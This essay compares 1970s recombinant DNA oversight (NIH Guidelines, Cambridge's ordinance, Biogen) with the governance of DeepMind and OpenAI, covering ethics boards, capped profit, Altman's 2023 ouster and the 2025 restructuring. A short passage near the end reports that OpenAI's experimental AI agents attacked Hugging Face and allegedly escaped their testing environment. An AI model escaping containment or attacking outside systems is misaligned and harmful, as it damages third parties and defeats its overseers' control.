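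It is less clear how hard the drug companies and their trade association lobbied. They may have had little to fear from a federal law. According to a trade magazine report preserved with *Letter from G. Willard Fornell to Norman J. Letker* (1977), every drug company contacted claimed to be following the Guidelines voluntarily. The companies also thought they could meet federal requirements better than other laboratories could. In *Molecular Politics*, a history of American and British policy on genetic engineering, Wright (1994) titles part of her chapter on the failed bills "Biomedical Research as an 'Affected Industry'", a good description because the universities behaved much as a regulated industry would in 1977.

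In 1978, Kennedy and another senator, Adlai Stevenson III, instead asked the health secretary, Joseph Califano, to impose the Guidelines on everyone under an old law against communicable diseases. His department's lawyers thought this might exceed his authority, and he never did. Stevenson's last attempt, in 1980, would only have required companies to tell the government what they were doing, but Congress took no action on that either.

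### Synthetic genes and a breach at UCSF

The Guidelines still affected Genentech's early science, because much of it took place in university laboratories. They set containment levels partly by where the DNA came from. Genes copied from human cells required some of the strictest containment, since human DNA might carry something unknown, such as a dormant virus. A gene that chemists had built from its component parts faced lighter rules because it contained only the sequence they had chosen.

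Genentech's partners at the City of Hope medical center, near Los Angeles, built genes this way. For the hormone somatostatin, the method was roughly as follows:

1. Biochemists already knew the order of the hormone's 14 amino acids, the links in a protein chain. The chemists worked out a DNA sequence that would code for them and assembled it.
2. Boyer's laboratory at UCSF put the sequence into a plasmid, directly after a bacterial gene. Between the two was the code for one extra amino acid, methionine.
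3. The bacteria read straight through and made a single long protein with somatostatin at the end. In this form the hormone had no biological activity.
4. The scientists treated the protein with cyanogen bromide, a chemical that cuts at methionine. Somatostatin contains no methionine, so it came off whole.

Human insulin consists of two short chains, also without methionine, so the same approach worked for it the following year. The team chose this approach partly because of the rules, but also because short genes were practical to build and it could choose a sequence that bacteria would read easily. Human growth hormone has 191 amino acids, which made its gene too long to build conveniently, so Genentech copied most of the gene from human tissue. By the time Genentech published the result in 1979, the NIH had relaxed its requirements.

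Walter Gilbert, who helped found Biogen, was copying insulin genes at Harvard. He feared that local restrictions would delay his experiments, so he used his Biogen connections to do some of them at Porton Down, Britain's biological warfare research center, according to *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025).

The best-known breach of the Guidelines in these years occurred in William Rutter's laboratory at UCSF. Early in 1977, his group cloned an insulin gene in a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified as safe to use. The scientists later destroyed the clones and started again with another plasmid. The university's biosafety committee did not hear about the breach for months, and the NIH learned of it only when a journalist from *Science* called. At a Senate hearing that November, Stevenson took Rutter and Boyer through the events step by step. He warned them that they would be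 to blame if new laws followed for all their colleagues.

At about the same time, it also emerged that nobody had sent the NIH the required paperwork for the somatostatin experiment in Boyer's laboratory. The explanation was that Genentech had paid for the experiment by contract. So the gap in the Guidelines caused confusion even inside a university that they were supposed to bind.

Companies had no duty to report their mistakes, so the evidence does not show that they were more careful than universities. By 1981 the Office of Technology Assessment knew of three violations, none of which had threatened anyone's health. It pointed out that so few reports could mean either that people were obeying the rules or that violations were going undetected. Stevenson's subcommittee thought that most researchers had followed the Guidelines conscientiously, but that others had "substituted their own judgments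 of safety for those of NIH".

### Voluntary compliance and the 10-liter limit

The 1978 Guidelines required approval from the NIH director to grow more than 10 liters of bacteria containing recombinant DNA. Ten liters is enough for most research, but a pilot plant needs at least ten times as much, and a drug factory may need thousands of liters. The limit therefore mattered mainly to companies, although the Guidelines did not bind them.

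Companies applied for approval anyway, and the RAC began reviewing their requests in September 1979. Applicants had to show that they had characterized their recombinant DNA thoroughly and that it contained no harmful sequences. In the early reviews they also had to describe their laboratory practices and containment equipment. If the RAC was satisfied, it recommended approval and the director decided. Companies got permission to produce insulin, growth hormone, somatostatin and interferon on a large scale. They had to apply again each time they increased the volume, which many considered unnecessary.

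Companies that described their processes to the NIH risked informing their competitors, because the public can request most records that a federal agency holds. In January 1980 the NIH added a section on voluntary compliance to the Guidelines, which let a company show its documents to a government information officer before formally submitting them. If the officer thought the government would have to release them, the company got them back. The RAC discussed companies' applications in closed meetings.

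These protections made it easier for companies to take part but weakened the review. A company could withhold important information as a trade secret even if the government disagreed that it was one. Some RAC members objected to closed meetings and did not attend them, so the committee lost their expertise.

The new section also let companies register their experiments and ask the NIH to check the membership of their biosafety committees. To meet the Guidelines, a committee needed at least five members, and at least a fifth of them had to come from outside the company and represent the surrounding community. By 1983, 51 companies had registered committees.

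In April 1980 the NIH published recommendations for large-scale work. It described containment levels for production and asked each company to appoint a biological safety officer. It also asked companies working at the equivalent of P3 to monitor their workers' health. But in September the RAC stopped asking for details of equipment. After that, an applicant only had to name the containment level it would use, and its own biosafety committee would judge whether the plant met it. RAC members could visit to gather information, but they could not penalize a company for what they found.

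The RAC knew the voluntary scheme was weak. In May 1979 its members voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to support making the Guidelines compulsory for companies, but Califano kept them voluntary. The committee had no expert on industrial fermentation until January 1981, more than a year after it began judging fermentation plans. Patricia King, a lawyer on the committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because the RAC was giving a stamp of approval without any authority. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director, did not want his agency to become a regulator. According to the foreword to his memoir, he encouraged the RAC to handle companies' applications until agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) were ready to do so.

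The Office of Technology Assessment gave several reasons why companies complied with rules that nobody could enforce. If someone sued a company for negligence, the court would probably look first to the Guidelines to define reasonable care, and a company that had ignored them would almost certainly lose that part of the case. Congress might also still pass a law. And compliance was fairly cheap for drug makers, who already took similar precautions against contamination of their products. The office worried that later entrants, who had not lived through the years when a law seemed inevitable, might take shortcuts. It found no evidence that companies were breaking the rules, but with so little monitoring this is only mildly reassuring.

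Drug companies also had to satisfy the FDA, which had real power over them. The agency treated every drug made with recombinant DNA as new, even if it was identical to an approved one, because the bacteria used to make it might introduce unfamiliar contaminants or be genetically unstable. It examined how each drug was manufactured as well as whether it worked. A company that had defied one federal health agency would have found it awkward to ask another to trust its manufacturing. By the mid-1980s, according to the National Academies' *Governmental Regulation of Biotechnology*, several companies were bypassing the RAC and going straight to the agency that would have to approve their product.

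The FDA's job was to protect patients, so it probably could not have used its manufacturing rules to protect a factory's workers or neighbors. Local governments were the neighbors' main representatives.

### Cambridge and Biogen

The dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, began in 1976 with Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory. Mayor Alfred Vellucci read about it in a local newspaper and called public hearings. He had been fighting the university for years and had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking, but the city also had practical reasons for concern, because it was densely populated and its sewers overflowed into the Charles River. Vellucci asked why scientists could not do such work in a more secure, remote laboratory.

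The city council imposed a moratorium that lasted about seven months and appointed a citizens' board to study the question. Its members included a nurse, a social worker, an engineer and a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business. None of them knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand, according to Talbot, and they heard more than 75 hours of testimony. The board recommended letting the research continue under the NIH Guidelines, with some additions. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that made the Guidelines compulsory for everyone in the city, banned P4 work and set up a Cambridge Biohazards Committee to oversee the institutions' own committees.

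Scientists resented the city's restrictions. David Baltimore of MIT, who had helped organize the Asilomar conference, wrote to his university that "we need to be cloning now" and complained that the city was forbidding experiments that the NIH allowed.

Three years later Biogen was looking for a site for its first American laboratory. Until then it had spread its research over several countries, partly so that no single city or government could stop it. One of its investors warned that the biohazards committee would restrict what the company could do in Cambridge and suggested neighboring towns. But the American scientists on Biogen's advisory board insisted on being close to MIT or Harvard. The company's finance executive found nothing suitable in Somerville, and officials in Malden were uneasy about the work. Internal documents that Scheffler found show that the executive recommended Cambridge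 because it had already been through its dispute over the work, while other towns were still uncertain.

Kenneth Novack, Biogen's lawyer, said much the same in public. He said the city could have banned the work or left it alone, but had instead allowed it under rules that Biogen already followed. "There is a degree of predictability in dealing with Cambridge," he told the student newspaper, as McKibben quotes him in *The Gene-Splicers Return*.

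The city had repealed the ordinance by mistake in 1978, and the biohazards committee had lost so many members that it could barely function. Biogen's letter of inquiry revealed the error. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) describes the company as reminding the city to reinstate the law. Biogen then helped write the new version.

At a hearing on Biogen's plans in October 1980, residents were frightened. One of them, Mary Nicolaro, asked how the city could in good conscience allow houses next to such a plant. Sheldon Krimsky, who had served on the citizens' board, wanted the city to license private laboratories because no federal rule bound them. Gilbert replied that a company's research was narrower and more practical than a university's, and Biogen promised to follow the Guidelines. Vellucci proposed banning private companies from P3 work. With about 100 jobs at stake, McKibben reports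 in *City Hears Debate on Biogen Plans*, Biogen executive André Muller answered that a ban would make the company reconsider, and that it would go elsewhere if the city did not want it.

During the detailed negotiations that followed, members of the reconvened citizens' board discovered that many buildings near the site had wooden sewer pipes more than a century old, which were known to leak into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilize its waste before releasing it. It also accepted inspections, health monitoring for its workers and fees to cover the cost.

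Biogen would not accept an annual review of its permit because it was about to spend millions of dollars on the building and feared that the city might change its mind at any time. With a hypothetical one in ten chance of the council refusing the permit each year, the plant would have only about a one in three chance of lasting ten years. The city settled for an annual inspection. In April 1981 the council passed the new ordinance by eight votes to one, with Vellucci against. Biogen's president said the ordinance held "no surprises".

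In the spring of 1982 the company asked to build a pilot plant that would grow bacteria in volumes 100 times greater than the ordinance normally allowed. This time no residents came to the hearings to object.

Then, on June 4, a Biogen technician poured five gallons (about 19 liters) of genetically engineered *E. coli* down a sink, although Biogen had promised the city that it would sterilize its waste. The company said the organism was not dangerous, but city officials questioned it sharply, and Biogen's president ended up taking water samples from the sewers near the laboratory.

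The plant still opened about a year after the spill. Vellucci came to the ribbon-cutting and joked that the company's treasurer was already on his way to city hall with the taxes. Factories had been leaving Cambridge for decades, and a new state law limited how much the city could raise from property taxes, so the city was glad to have a growing company. The head of another firm, Genetics Institute, recalled that Vellucci had warned him before a public hearing in 1982: "I'm going to roast you [...] but don't worry I want you here."

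Settling the rules before the accident probably helped Biogen. The city already had an inspection system and a committee that knew the company, so it could ask what had gone wrong without reconsidering whether to allow gene splicing at all. How much this helped is uncertain, because the promise of jobs and taxes also gave the city a reason to keep allowing the work.

### Why firms stayed under strict local rules

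Although Cambridge had the strictest local rules in the country, the Boston area became the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies. *Consensus from Controversy* (Feldman and Lowe, 2008) argues that the ordinance unexpectedly created a good environment for business and anchored the industry there. It emphasizes the open process behind the ordinance, which informed citizens and involved them in the decision. Muller made a similar point in 1980, saying that people in Cambridge should be better informed about DNA because the city had already debated it.

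Scheffler's explanation has more to do with construction loans. Venture capitalists would pay for scientists but not buildings, so companies had to borrow from ordinary banks. A laboratory could cost four times as much as an office of the same size and was hard to use for anything else. Bankers wanted to know whether the plant would still have its permits and sewer connection in ten years. Lenders and landlords began asking the Cambridge Biohazards Committee for proof that a company had passed its review.

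The experience of Genetics Institute supports him. Late in 1980 the company chose a building in Somerville, a city close to Harvard with no rules on recombinant DNA. In a letter to the city, it blamed the early safety fears on left-wing radicals and publicity-seeking politicians. About 200 residents came to a meeting, the aldermen seemed ready to ban the research, and the company gave up on the site. It tried Boston next, where hundreds of people turned out and a councilor introduced an ordinance. The company opened a laboratory there, but it had no room to expand into manufacturing, and in 1982 it moved to Cambridge.

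In California, by contrast, companies tried to avoid local rules. Genentech settled in industrial South San Francisco partly because it feared that other towns would regulate it, and one of its lawyers complained publicly about "Draconian" measures. Cetus, another early firm, put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville to avoid Berkeley's rules. When Emeryville passed its own, Cetus stayed and hoped that nobody would enforce them.

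Both strategies make sense if companies wanted to avoid surprises. Having no rules was fine where the neighbors were calm, but around Boston they were already alarmed, and a company without a settled procedure could lose months to a public fight. Still, Biogen and Genetics Institute were looking in the area because it was close to MIT and Harvard. The rules may have determined which city they chose there, but may have had little to do with why the industry grew up around Boston.

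Companies later promoted such rules themselves. In the early 1990s the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, an industry group, offered towns a model ordinance based on Cambridge's. It gave decisions to the local board of health rather than to public hearings, which suited companies that wanted oversight without another hearing like the one in Somerville. By 2024, 90 communities in the area had some kind of regulation.

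### Compliance and the loosening of the rules

Companies seem to have followed the rules because they needed to borrow money, get along with their neighbors and win approval for their drugs, and compliance helped with all three. Susan Wright puts more weight on power. She argues that much scientific uncertainty remained throughout the period, so evidence alone cannot explain why the government relaxed its controls so quickly. In her account, commercial interests and the fear of losing a new industry to other countries helped loosen the rules until they required very little of anyone. In her chapter titles, she describes "derailing" legislation and "dismantling" the NIH's controls.

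The rules certainly loosened fast:

- **December 1978:** the NIH lowered containment for most experiments and exempted the least risky ones.
- **January 1980:** it lowered containment for many experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the strain that about 80% of studies used. Many of the scientists concerned no longer had to send it details of their work.
- **November 1980:** it stopped registering or reviewing about 97% of permitted experiments.
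- **July 1981:** it exempted most work with K-12 from the Guidelines altogether.

In April 1981 the RAC also considered a proposal from Baltimore and another biologist, Allan Campbell, to turn the remaining Guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. After months of argument, it voted 17 to 3 to greatly simplify the Guidelines but keep them compulsory for institutions with NIH funding.

Wright compares the United States with Britain, where the advisory committee included trade union representatives of laboratory workers. For a few years, British policy differed from American policy. After 1978, worries about international competition prevailed, and the two countries' policies converged again. The unions' apparent influence suggests that policy did not depend only on new evidence about the risks.

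Commercial interests can't fully explain why the rules were loosened. The Falmouth workshop took place in June 1977, before Genentech had made a human protein, and the people who pressed hardest for looser rules in those years were academics who wanted to get on with their experiments. The predicted harms also failed to appear. Industry does not appear to have captured the RAC, since in 1979 more of its members voted for making the rules binding on companies than against. In 1981 the NIH was still reviewing large-scale production, which mattered most to companies, after it had stopped reviewing nearly all ordinary research.

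In 1981, when the federal rules were already being loosened, Biogen accepted obligations in Cambridge that went beyond the NIH's requirements. Its need for a permit and a loan can explain this, but undemanding federal rules cannot. But Biogen accepted only rules it could work under. It refused annual permit reviews and threatened to leave over a ban on P3 work that would have affected a single room in its planned laboratory.

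Wright's explanation matters most for understanding why none of the early firms seems to have had to give up a valuable product to obey the rules. The rules loosened just as the companies began to manufacture. The Office of Technology Assessment identified some delays while drug companies built better containment, and a head start of about a year for two European groups while the United States prohibited cloning the hepatitis B virus. These were real setbacks, but a company with good prospects could survive them.

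## How control of DeepMind and OpenAI was meant to protect their purpose

Genentech and Biogen had ordinary boards that answered to shareholders, and their safety rules came from outside, mainly from the NIH and the city of Cambridge. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI had no such rules. They tried to protect the public with contracts and charters that would keep investors from deciding what happened to AGI. But both labs needed far more money than their founders had, and the people who supplied it gained power that those documents had not given them.

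### The ethics board that Google promised DeepMind

DeepMind's founders did not have to sell the company to Google in 2014. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, which draws on interviews with 25 people, most of them anonymous, reports that DeepMind had plenty of cash and planned to fund its research by designing games. But Google could offer far more money and computing power. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms, and Google paid about $600 million.

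Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, told The Guardian in 2017 that, as far as he knew, Google's offer was not the best financially, and that the founders accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board. Tallinn did not take part in the negotiations, but if he is right, the founders gave up money partly for this protection, which is better evidence that they cared about it than any statement they made.

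They put the promise into a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. According to Hodson's sources, it gave an Ethics Board control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, if it was ever built, and kept Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. All three founders reportedly sat on the board. As DeepMind's owner, Google controlled everything else.

The board first met in August 2015 at SpaceX, the rocket company of Elon Musk, who was a member. Four months later, Musk helped found OpenAI as a rival to DeepMind. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the board never met again. Its design was flawed because the outsiders who knew enough about AGI to oversee it, and worried enough to want to, were also the people most likely to start a competing lab.

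Outsiders could not see what the board was doing. In January 2016 Hassabis told reporters that it was "progressing very well" and that its purpose so far was to bring its members up to speed. A year later DeepMind still would not tell The Guardian who belonged to the board or whether it had officially met. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the company's silence, saying that it was probably more important for such a board to work well than to start quickly, but this board seems to have done neither.

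Even a board that met every month would have had little to do at first, because it had control only over technology that DeepMind had not yet built. Meanwhile, Google could reorganize the company as it liked, and in 2018 it took over DeepMind Health, the division that made Streams, a program that warned hospital doctors when a patient was getting worse. Because Streams needed medical records from Britain's National Health Service, Mustafa Suleyman had set up an Independent Review Panel of outside experts. He had also promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services. Google gave the hospitals three days' notice of the takeover. DeepMind said that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent.

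One panel member, Mike Bracken, had already quit in December 2017. According to Hodson's sources, he thought the panel was mostly window dressing, and Suleyman had scoffed when Bracken asked for powers like those of a company's outside directors. DeepMind said it did not recall this. Julian Huppert, who led the panel, argued that its members' freedom to speak in public made it more radical than Bracken had expected. The members could criticize Google's takeover but had no vote on it.

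### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

By 2017 DeepMind's founders wanted to change who controlled the whole company. In *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis, Sebastian Mallaby describes one plan for a board of nine: three members from DeepMind, three from Google's parent company Alphabet, and three independents. The independents would have cast the deciding votes when the two companies disagreed. For those votes to bind Alphabet, it would have had to give up a sole owner's usual right to replace the board. The founders also proposed a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought no single company should control such powerful AI.

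DeepMind's founders had some leverage. Hodson found that many employees felt closer to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, which preferred to keep them at DeepMind rather than lose them to Facebook or Apple. DeepMind's successes, such as when its program AlphaGo beat a champion Go player in 2016, were also good publicity for its owner. But DeepMind could not cover its own costs. In 2017 it billed other Alphabet companies £54 million, spent £200 million on staff alone and lost £282 million. If the founders had left, they would have needed another backer to cover losses of that size, and that backer would probably have wanted control too.

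Google responded to the attempt by raising pay for the founders and their staff, according to The New York Times, and they stayed. The talks went on until 2021. That April, Hassabis told employees that the talks had failed, The Wall Street Journal reported the following month. Google had decided it made no sense to give up control of a company it had put so much money into. From then on, a panel of mostly senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work.

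In April 2023, with ChatGPT threatening Google's search business, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI group, Google Brain, and put Hassabis in charge of the combined lab. The merger gave him more authority inside Google but ended what remained of DeepMind's separation from the company. If he and Alphabet's directors disagreed about releasing a model, he could only persuade them or resign, though he may have wanted to be as careful as before. It is unclear whether the 2014 agreement would still apply if the merged lab built AGI.

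### OpenAI as a nonprofit and a capped-profit company

OpenAI began with stronger protection than DeepMind. It was a nonprofit corporation, so it had no shareholders who could sell it, and its directors had a legal duty to its mission. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is supposed to benefit, who for OpenAI are "all of humanity". But nobody would invest in a nonprofit, and OpenAI's donors gave far less than the $1 billion its founders had announced.

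In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company, OpenAI LP, under the nonprofit. OpenAI (2019) explained that it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing and staff, and that it knew of no existing legal form that would let it raise the money and still serve its mission. It invented one with these terms:

- The nonprofit's board controlled the company.
- Investors and employees signed papers accepting that the mission came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". A big purple box at the top drew attention to this.
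- Only a minority of directors could hold a stake at any one time. Those who did could not vote on matters where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.
- Each investor's return had a cap, and any profit above it went to the nonprofit.

OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. In TechCrunch's example, someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the other $500 million would go to the nonprofit. This cap would matter only if OpenAI became one of the most profitable investments in history. Its leaders thought it might, and expected that success would create "orders of magnitude more value" than they owed to investors and staff.

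Later investors negotiated their own caps. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", according to the online post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. In 2023 The Economist reported a rule change that would let the cap rise by 20% a year from 2025. The people who designed the cap could also loosen it, and they had warned in 2019 that they might "update our implementation as the world changes".

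Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019 and became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling its technology. Microsoft's rights did not extend to AGI, which OpenAI reserved for the nonprofit to govern. Brockman told Fortune in 2019 that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology, and would refuse if a license went against the mission. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and supplied the computers OpenAI ran on, but it had no seat on the board.

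### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman. The four were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three directors from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who studied AI policy at Georgetown University. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples.

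They clearly had the legal authority to do this, but they lost within five days:

- **November 17:** Brockman resigned in protest, and some senior researchers followed him. Microsoft's managers had heard about the dismissal only shortly before the public did.
- **November 19:** Talks about bringing Altman back broke down. The directors hired Emmett Shear, who had run the video streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive.
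- **November 20:** Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team there. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to join them unless the directors resigned. Sutskever, who now regretted his vote, signed it too.
- **November 21:** The directors agreed to Altman's return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Lawrence Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined.

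OpenAI's directors controlled the company, but its most valuable assets were the staff, who could resign, and the models, which Microsoft already had a license to use on its own computers. Nadella told an interviewer that week that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them".

Unlike most employees who quit in protest, these employees would have given up very little. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone, and they could have continued much the same work with the same colleagues under the same boss. Many were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's removal put that deal at risk. The employees had agreed in writing that the mission came before their financial stakes. The agreement let the directors make decisions that cost employees money, but it did not oblige anyone to stay.

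This left the directors in a weak position even if they cared only about the mission. If they held firm, they would control a nearly empty company while its former staff built the same AI inside Microsoft, with no nonprofit above them. According to the staff letter, the directors had told OpenAI's managers that destroying the company "would be consistent with the mission". That is a defensible reading of the papers investors and employees had signed, but the staff cited the remark as evidence that the directors were unfit to oversee OpenAI.

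Money was only part of the reason employees signed the letter. The directors had also asked hundreds of people to accept the removal of a popular leader without telling them why. Toner gave detailed reasons only in May 2024, when she said on a podcast that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Some employees might have hesitated to sign if they had heard this in November 2023.

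The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the affair. In March 2024 the firm concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and Altman then rejoined the board. The firm also found that the directors had acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety. We therefore can't tell from the episode whether OpenAI's directors could have stopped the release of a dangerous model, but it showed that they could not replace the chief executive without the consent of the staff and Microsoft.

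### How the nonprofit kept control in 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The business would become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would fund charitable work in health care, education and science. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it operates, supervise charities and could have sued to block the plan. Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California pressed OpenAI to change it. In May 2025 the company agreed to keep the nonprofit in control, and it completed the restructuring on October 28.

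Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, compared the old structure, the first proposal and the outcome in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The table draws on that comparison.

| | Old structure (2019–2025) | First proposal (December 2024) | Outcome (October 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Directs the whole business | Only a minority shareholder's votes | Appoints directors; approves safety and security decisions |
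| Mission ahead of profit | Always | Never guaranteed | In safety and security decisions |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special rule | No special rule beyond the powers above |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profit above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26%, worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant |

Whether the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, got a good price for the profits above the caps is hard to judge, because it depends on how much profit OpenAI eventually makes. Suppose, for illustration, that the old caps would have let investors and employees keep $1 trillion in total. If OpenAI made $10 trillion in profit, the foundation would have received about $9 trillion under the old rules, but would receive about $2.6 trillion from its new shares. If OpenAI made $500 billion, the foundation would have received $10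 billion from its old 2%, but would receive $130 billion from its new shares. In effect, the foundation gave up most of its claim on the enormous wealth AGI might create, the outcome OpenAI's founders had been preparing for, in exchange for a much larger share of the profits from ordinary commercial success.

The warrant makes up for some of this. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it entitles the foundation to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI was worth about $500 billion at the time, so a tenfold rise would value it at roughly $5 trillion. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the foundation a reason to favor speed when the public would benefit from caution.

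### The attorneys general's conditions

Under a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Department of Justice (2025), only the foundation can appoint directors of the business, OpenAI Group. The foundation can also remove directors, but Not For Private Gain found in OpenAI's corporate filings that shareholders can do so too. A two-thirds shareholder vote can dismiss up to a third of the board in any 12 months.

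When the restructuring closed, the foundation owned 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If each share carries one vote, removing a director against the foundation's wishes would take about 90% of the other shareholders' votes, which they could not reach without Microsoft. The foundation would then choose the replacement, so shareholders could remove a director who cost them money but could not easily take over the board.

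The conditions on safety and security are much stricter than ordinary PBC law. On these issues, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions and can stop the release of a model even if its risks fall within OpenAI's own thresholds. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the business, but he can attend its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

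These protections have gaps. The committee's powers depend partly on a September 2024 document that OpenAI has not published. The foundation keeps its control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its board can give up. The foundation must notify California's attorney general at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control or mission, which gives the state time to object or go to court but not the power to veto the change.

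A more serious weakness is that the foundation and the business have nearly the same directors. When the restructuring closed, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the board of the business, which OpenAI said would avoid "fragmented governance". In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that the heads of two financial companies, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, would join both boards. By that autumn nine of the foundation's 11 directors sat on both, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year. It also reports that Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo personally held shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it.

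These people have every reason to want a high valuation as directors of the business, but as directors of the foundation they are supposed to overrule the business when the mission requires it. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* adds that the foundation's board members largely defer to Altman. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The directors of 2023 did try to assert their authority, but they failed, so their attempt hardly weakens his point.

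One of the foundation's appointments is hard to dismiss as symbolic. In September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who would serve only on the foundation's board, it chose Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He has only one of 11 votes on the full board, but he also sits on the Safety and Security Committee, where one vote counts for more.

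OpenAI's oversight faced a serious test before Christiano joined. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was experimenting with attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, for about two and a half days. That November, California sued both OpenAI's foundation and its business. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped their testing environment, and repeatedly put growth and speed ahead of safety.

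The committee could not have prevented this by stopping a release, because the models were still in testing. But it also had a general duty to oversee safety during development, and if the allegations are true, its oversight was inadequate. The state sued under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any company whatever its mission. California therefore did not need the special conditions of 2025 to bring this case, though they may still help the attorney general get information and negotiate.

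### What the jury decided in *Musk v. Altman*

Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the founding mission for commercial interests, especially through the partnership with Microsoft. He sought $150 billion. The case went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California, in 2026. That May, nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that he had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the case (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

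People have a limited time to sue, usually counted from when they learned, or should have learned, of the alleged wrong. If that time has run out, the jury does not have to decide whether the wrong took place. The verdict was an important victory for OpenAI because it removed a threat to the company's structure and finances, but it did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission.

At trial, OpenAI argued that it had needed the capped-profit structure to pay for research and computing, and that Musk himself had once supported a commercial structure. His 2017 emails confirm the second claim. He also sought control of OpenAI that year, which made his later defense of the nonprofit less convincing.

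Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem for anyone who wants to enforce a founding purpose. OpenAI moved away from its original form in stages over about six years, and each stage looked modest at the time. A donor who sues early may struggle to prove much harm, but one who waits until the change is obvious may miss the deadline, as Musk did.

### OpenAI's delayed share offering

OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In September, Sam Altman announced a delay. He said it was an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Chen, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't file for IPO this year*). Fears of an AI catastrophe had been growing for several days (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026, *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*).

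By December 1 OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It was also trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but investors showed less interest than it expected. Altman's concern about safety may have been sincere, but OpenAI's difficulty selling shares privately was another good reason to postpone a public offering.

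The foundation would keep its right to appoint directors if OpenAI went public. But a listing would bring in many more shareholders who bought for the financial return, and selling new shares would reduce the foundation's percentage of the votes on removing directors. Not For Private Gain says OpenAI's plans to go public may also explain why the nonprofit lost its right to govern AGI, since that right would have been hard to reconcile with a listing.

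### Whether OpenAI had to change to raise money

OpenAI's leaders have defended each change in much the same way, saying that building AGI cost more than donors would give and that investors wanted a return and a familiar kind of share. Taylor (2025) added in *Built to benefit everyone* that the foundation now benefits directly from the company's success, because its shares rise in value and it can spend the money on its charitable work. The foundation has promised $25 billion for health research and for protecting society against AI's risks.

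The defense is convincing for 2019. Microsoft alone invested several times as much that year as all the donors had given, and far more later. OpenAI could not have built GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, with donations on that scale. The terms OpenAI offered investors also kept the nonprofit in charge, at least on paper.

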